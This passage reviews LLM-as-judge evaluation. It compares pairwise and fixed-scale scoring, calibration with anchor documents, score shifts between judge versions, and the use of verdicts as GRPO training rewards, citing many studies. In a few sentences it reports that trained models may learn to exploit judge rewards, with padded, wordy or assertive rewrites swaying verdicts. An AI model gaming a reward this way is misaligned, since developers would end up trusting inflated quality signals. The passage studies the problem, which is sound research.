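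More training data could also explain part of the gain. Adding the pairs nearly doubled the number of training examples, and the new responses were informative on their own. A fair control would have added the new responses as individual examples with their own labels. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the ranges they report reflect variation in the judge's answers, not variation between training runs.

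The trained judge also beat much larger models that had no training on the task, the best of which, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6. Part of the gap arises because the trained judge had learned how each dataset assigns its labels. On the test of whether a text reads as AI-written, a majority vote of five language models determined the correct answer, and GPT 5.6 scored only 35.9. On the correctness test, the same question could appear in both the training and test data with different answers, which may have made the test easier for the trained judge.

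Each criterion needed roughly 400 to 700 labelled responses, and each response took at least three extra calls, one to write its counterpart and two to check it. This work is worthwhile for a company that checks thousands of responses a day, but not for a council with 20 bus reports. The method has also been tried only on yes-or-no criteria, where two good reports would both pass and tie. Neither training experiment used long documents. Pair2Score read at most 512 tokens of each essay, and the Qwen judge's training examples were limited to 2,048 tokens, including the instructions.

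## When is a score on a fixed scale needed?

Both consultants might assume that the bus garage's power supply can charge the whole fleet overnight. If it can't, both budgets leave out the cost of a new substation, and the council can't use either report. A pairwise judge that detects the error in both reports will still try to pick the better one based on their other differences. Allowing a tie doesn't help, because two excellent reports could tie too. The council needs a judgement of each report on its own to find out whether it is good enough to act on.

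A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how large the difference is. Many verdicts can be combined into Bradley–Terry scores, but the gap between two scores measures how consistently the judge prefers one report, not how much better it is. A judge might prefer a report 99% of the time only because it has one fewer typing error. The scale also has no natural pass mark, because adding five points to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

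Comparing work on different tasks is harder still. If one consultant wins 80% of comparisons on buses and another wins 60% on parking, the parking consultant may have had stronger rivals. Individual scores can be compared across tasks, but only if a 7 means the same quality for both subjects.

The council could set a pass mark using comparisons by asking whether each new report beats one that experts consider barely acceptable. This works for only one task at a time. A well-written report with a disqualifying error might still win, so such errors need a separate yes-or-no check.

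### How closely do scores match expert scores?

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to put an LLM judge on the same scale as experts. Their method, DeepResearch-ReportEval, scores AI-written research reports individually. Three experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers adjusted the prompts by hand until GPT-4o's scores came close to the experts' averages. On a scale of 0 to 4, the remaining difference averaged 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, which measures how little a report repeats itself.

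These figures come from the same reports that guided the adjustments, so they probably make the judge look more accurate than it is. An average error of 0.72 is also large compared with the differences between research tools. When GPT-4o scored four commercial tools, their average overall quality ranged only from 2.93 to 3.54. Averaging over 100 reports cancels much of the random error in a tool's score, but an error of 0.72 could easily change whether a single report passes.

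Fan and colleagues also had experts rank three reports on each of the 120 questions, and they report that the judge's rankings were an exact match 61.11% of the time. It is unclear what this percentage counts, because no number of matches out of 120 gives 61.11%. It fits 220 out of 360, which could mean complete orders, individual ranks or pairs of reports. The result is far above the 17% expected from guessing complete orders, but guessing would be right 33% of the time for individual ranks and 50% for pairs.

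Small differences in score may not matter to a reader. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) tested this with systems that find evidence in scientific papers and use it to answer questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. People who didn't know the scores then compared 112 pairs of answers. The table covers the 61 votes in which they chose a winner and gives 95% intervals.

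| Gap between the scores | Judge agreed with the person | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 points | 11 of 22 (50%) | 31–69% |
| 2–4 points | 9 of 10 (90%) | 60–98% |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 (100%) | 88–100% |

Treating gaps of up to one point as ties raised overall agreement, including tie votes, from 63% to 77%. The perfect agreement on large gaps is less impressive because some of those pairs probably included a baseline that couldn't consult the papers and scored very low.

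Whether a system reaches a pass mark can also depend on which judge scores it. On 50 of the questions, Gemini's average score was above 9 for all six systems that consulted the papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was above 9 for only two of them, although the two judges' scores for individual answers correlated at 0.93.

### Grading against a reference answer

A reference answer and a detailed marking scheme should make a fixed scale easier to apply. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judges both, along with 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 mathematics problems. They repeated the test with 224 solutions that language models had written in the style of students. Human experts marked both sets.

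| Judge | Same mark as the expert: students / AI | At least two points off: students / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% / 57.8% | 26.3% / 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% / 67.6% | 28.7% / 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% / 51.6% | 41.1% / 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% / 37.4% | 48.7% / 43.4% |

A second person who marked 50 of the students' solutions gave the same mark as the first expert 82% of the time and was never two points off. So the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

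Having the right answer doesn't determine how strictly a judge should grade. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalize an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

Every judge did better on the AI-written solutions. This may be partly because software transcribed the students' handwriting, which can introduce errors. Even so, a council that plans to grade reports written by people shouldn't rely on a test that used AI-written ones.

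### Calibrating a judge to a human scale

If a judge is consistently too strict, a developer can measure its average error on documents with human scores, known as anchor documents, and subtract it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the most lenient of 12 judges scored the Brazilian exam essays 30 points out of 1000 too high on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points too low. Overall strictness doesn't affect correlation, and all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56.

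A judge's scoring errors can lead to many wrong decisions when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its average error with 100 anchor essays reduced the wrongly failed share to 10% but raised the wrongly passed share to 16%, so the judge still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the essays.

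A correction can adjust the spread of the scores as well as their average, as *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends for every new judge:

calibrated score = expert mean + (expert spread / judge spread) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

Suppose that experts gave the anchors an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the judge gave them an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new report that gets an 8.5 from the judge then has a calibrated score of:

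6 + (1.5 / 0.5) × (8.5 − 8) = 7.5

The calibrated scores use more of the scale, but calibration doesn't change the order of the documents or break ties. It triples the judge's random errors along with the real differences.

The number of anchors needed is less clear. In the Brazilian essay study, correcting the average error with ten anchors reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 anchors reduced it to 160. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. That test estimated the spread as well as the average, which takes more data. The essay judges also had large average errors, which were easy to detect.

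Putting the anchors in the prompt as worked examples did better than rescaling in the same test. The examples need human scores if the judge is to match a human scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a cheaper version in which the judge, rather than a person, scores the example. This may make the judge's scores more consistent, but it can't show whether they are all too high.

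### What happens when the judge changes?

Companies replace their models every few months, and a pass mark that suited one version may not suit the next. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The conference uses a four-point scale, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 favoured accepting was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. On 60 papers, the share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini.

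On a separate sample of about two dozen papers, 31% of the human reviews favoured acceptance. Opus 4.6 was too lenient, favouring acceptance for 82% of the papers, and the newer Opus 5.5 was too strict, favouring it for 12%.

The order of the papers changed less. Guo asked each version to estimate each paper's rank among all submissions, and on 57 papers the two versions' answers correlated at 0.73. The share of favoured papers fell so sharply partly because the 20 models gave almost every paper a 2 or a 3. When scores are that close to the cutoff, a slightly stricter judge rejects many more papers.

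Stating the standard in the prompt didn't help. When Guo told the judges that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%. Much of the difference between the versions came from the criticisms they wrote before scoring. When Guo removed the scores and had both versions rate each other's criticisms, those by Opus 5.5 led to a share of favoured papers 35 percentage points lower than those by Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model found that the papers' text supported more than 80% of each version's listed weaknesses.

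*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared consecutive versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals and found that newer judges aren't always stricter. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer version of Mistral Small gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the older version to the newer. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so only the step from explanation to score had failed.

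Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on anchor documents before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Scores rise or fall, but the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Order | Documents trade places more than they do between runs of one version | Score all the documents again |
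| Resolution | Most documents get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The anchors should resemble the documents that the judge will score. The newer version of Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the older one on anchors that included deliberately flawed proposals. It looked only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on ordinary proposals, which could have been due to chance.

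Detecting a change in the overall level can take fewer documents. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1000, so a school that changed versions between two exams would have seen scores fall sharply even if the essays were equally good. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the study's five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

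Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system being tested. It simulates a stricter judge by adding an instruction to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Anchor documents are useful here too because they stay the same, so any lasting change in their average score must come from the judge or its prompt.

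Keeping the same model version avoids these shifts until the company withdraws it, but scores can still vary between runs. Rankings can also change between versions, though often less than scores do. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about five of the 45 pairs in a ranking of systems.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use judges to train writing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An individual score can serve directly as the reward. With pairwise comparison, the reward can be an answer's win rate against the others.

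A common training method, GRPO, converts each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rewards of the other answers in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four reports score 8, 8, 8 and 8, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If they score 8, 8, 8 and 9, the last has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 9 give the same advantages. A one-point gap that is only noise therefore affects training as much as a real seven-point gap. *ArenaRL* (2026) attributes stalled or even harmful training to this problem.

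The example also shows that GRPO discards the absolute level of the scores, which is the main thing individual scoring adds. If every report in a group has the disqualifying error, the best of them still gets a positive advantage, whether the judge scores reports individually or compares them in pairs. A separate check can prevent this by giving them all the same failing reward. *RLMR* (2025), for example, adds a check to its score for writing quality, and a text passes only if it meets every stated constraint.

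Individual scores are useful for tracking progress. When the documents in a group are compared only with each other, their average win rate is always 50%, however much the model writing them improves, so developers who use comparisons need a separate test to measure improvement.

A model can learn to exploit rewards based on either individual scores or pairwise comparisons. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparisons make this harder by reducing the reward for padding. Experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest the opposite, since wordy and assertive rewrites changed more pairwise verdicts than individual scores.

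### Which reward trains better writers?

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward. The model searched the web and wrote eight reports on each question, and a larger Qwen model judged them with a rubric of five to seven items. One reward was based on comparisons of all 28 pairs of reports. Another was based on each report's total wins across several knockout tournaments with different pairings. The table shows the trained models' scores on *DeepResearch Bench*, including a retest with a judge not used in training.

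| Reward | First pass through the data | Second pass | First pass, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | – | 14.12 |
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| A score for each rubric item | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| The same, with each item normalized separately | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| Three tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 | – |
| Four tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 | – |

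Comparisons gave better results than individual scores after the first pass, and the new judge's scores also showed this. The retest covered a different tournament design, in which reports competed in groups of four and two advanced from each group. Models trained this way with one to four tournaments scored 38.64 to 43.06 with the new judge, higher than any model in the table. But after the second pass, comparing all pairs was no better than the best method based on individual scores. The model trained on one overall score fell back to its starting level. It may have learned to exploit the judge, but unstable training could also explain the drop.

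The tournaments' lead is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings. Scores after the first pass ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 and averaged 47.1, barely above the 46.25 for comparing all pairs.

The rewards also gave different weight to quality. Every report could earn a separate point for following the required format. Individual scores of 7 and 8 became rewards of 0.7 and 0.8, and that difference of 0.1 was small compared with the format point, while tournament rewards always ran from 0 to 1. Quality would therefore have had more influence in the tournaments early in training, when some reports still broke the format.

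Training for the first pass took about 11 hours with individual scores, 68 with comparisons in three tournaments and 89 with comparisons of all pairs.

*MatrixReward* (2026) is a closer test of the format because it used the same reward method with both kinds of judgement. Models trained with pairwise judgements averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.86 for those trained with individual scores. The best standard method based on individual scores reached about 56.

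Comparisons can also fail if the opponent is too strong. *QUEST* (Xie et al., 2026) first scored its model's research reports individually, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. About half the reports scored close to 1, so the scores couldn't separate good reports from poor ones. It then compared each report with one by a stronger model, but its own model lost almost every time, so nearly all the rewards were zero.

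They solved this by using the new report's share of the two reports' combined score, as RACE does. A share of at least 0.5 received the full reward, and lower shares received 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or nothing. A report that came close to the reference could therefore receive a partial reward. The researchers also used a cutoff of 0.475 on the same scale to choose training examples.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) kept wins, ties and losses but began with weaker opponents. For each writing task, they collected texts from the model itself and four stronger ones, then ranked them by individual score. The model first had to beat the weakest text, and after each win it faced a slightly better one. Average scores on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.17 to 84.49 for a Qwen model and from 84.04 to 87.29 for a Llama model. These gains are over the same models before reinforcement learning,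 so they don't show how much the pairwise format contributed.

Coarse individual rewards can work too. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a judge that gave each text only a yes or a no generally trained better writing models than a reward model with continuous scores did. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by training it against a text generator, so the judge may have done better because its verdicts were more accurate.
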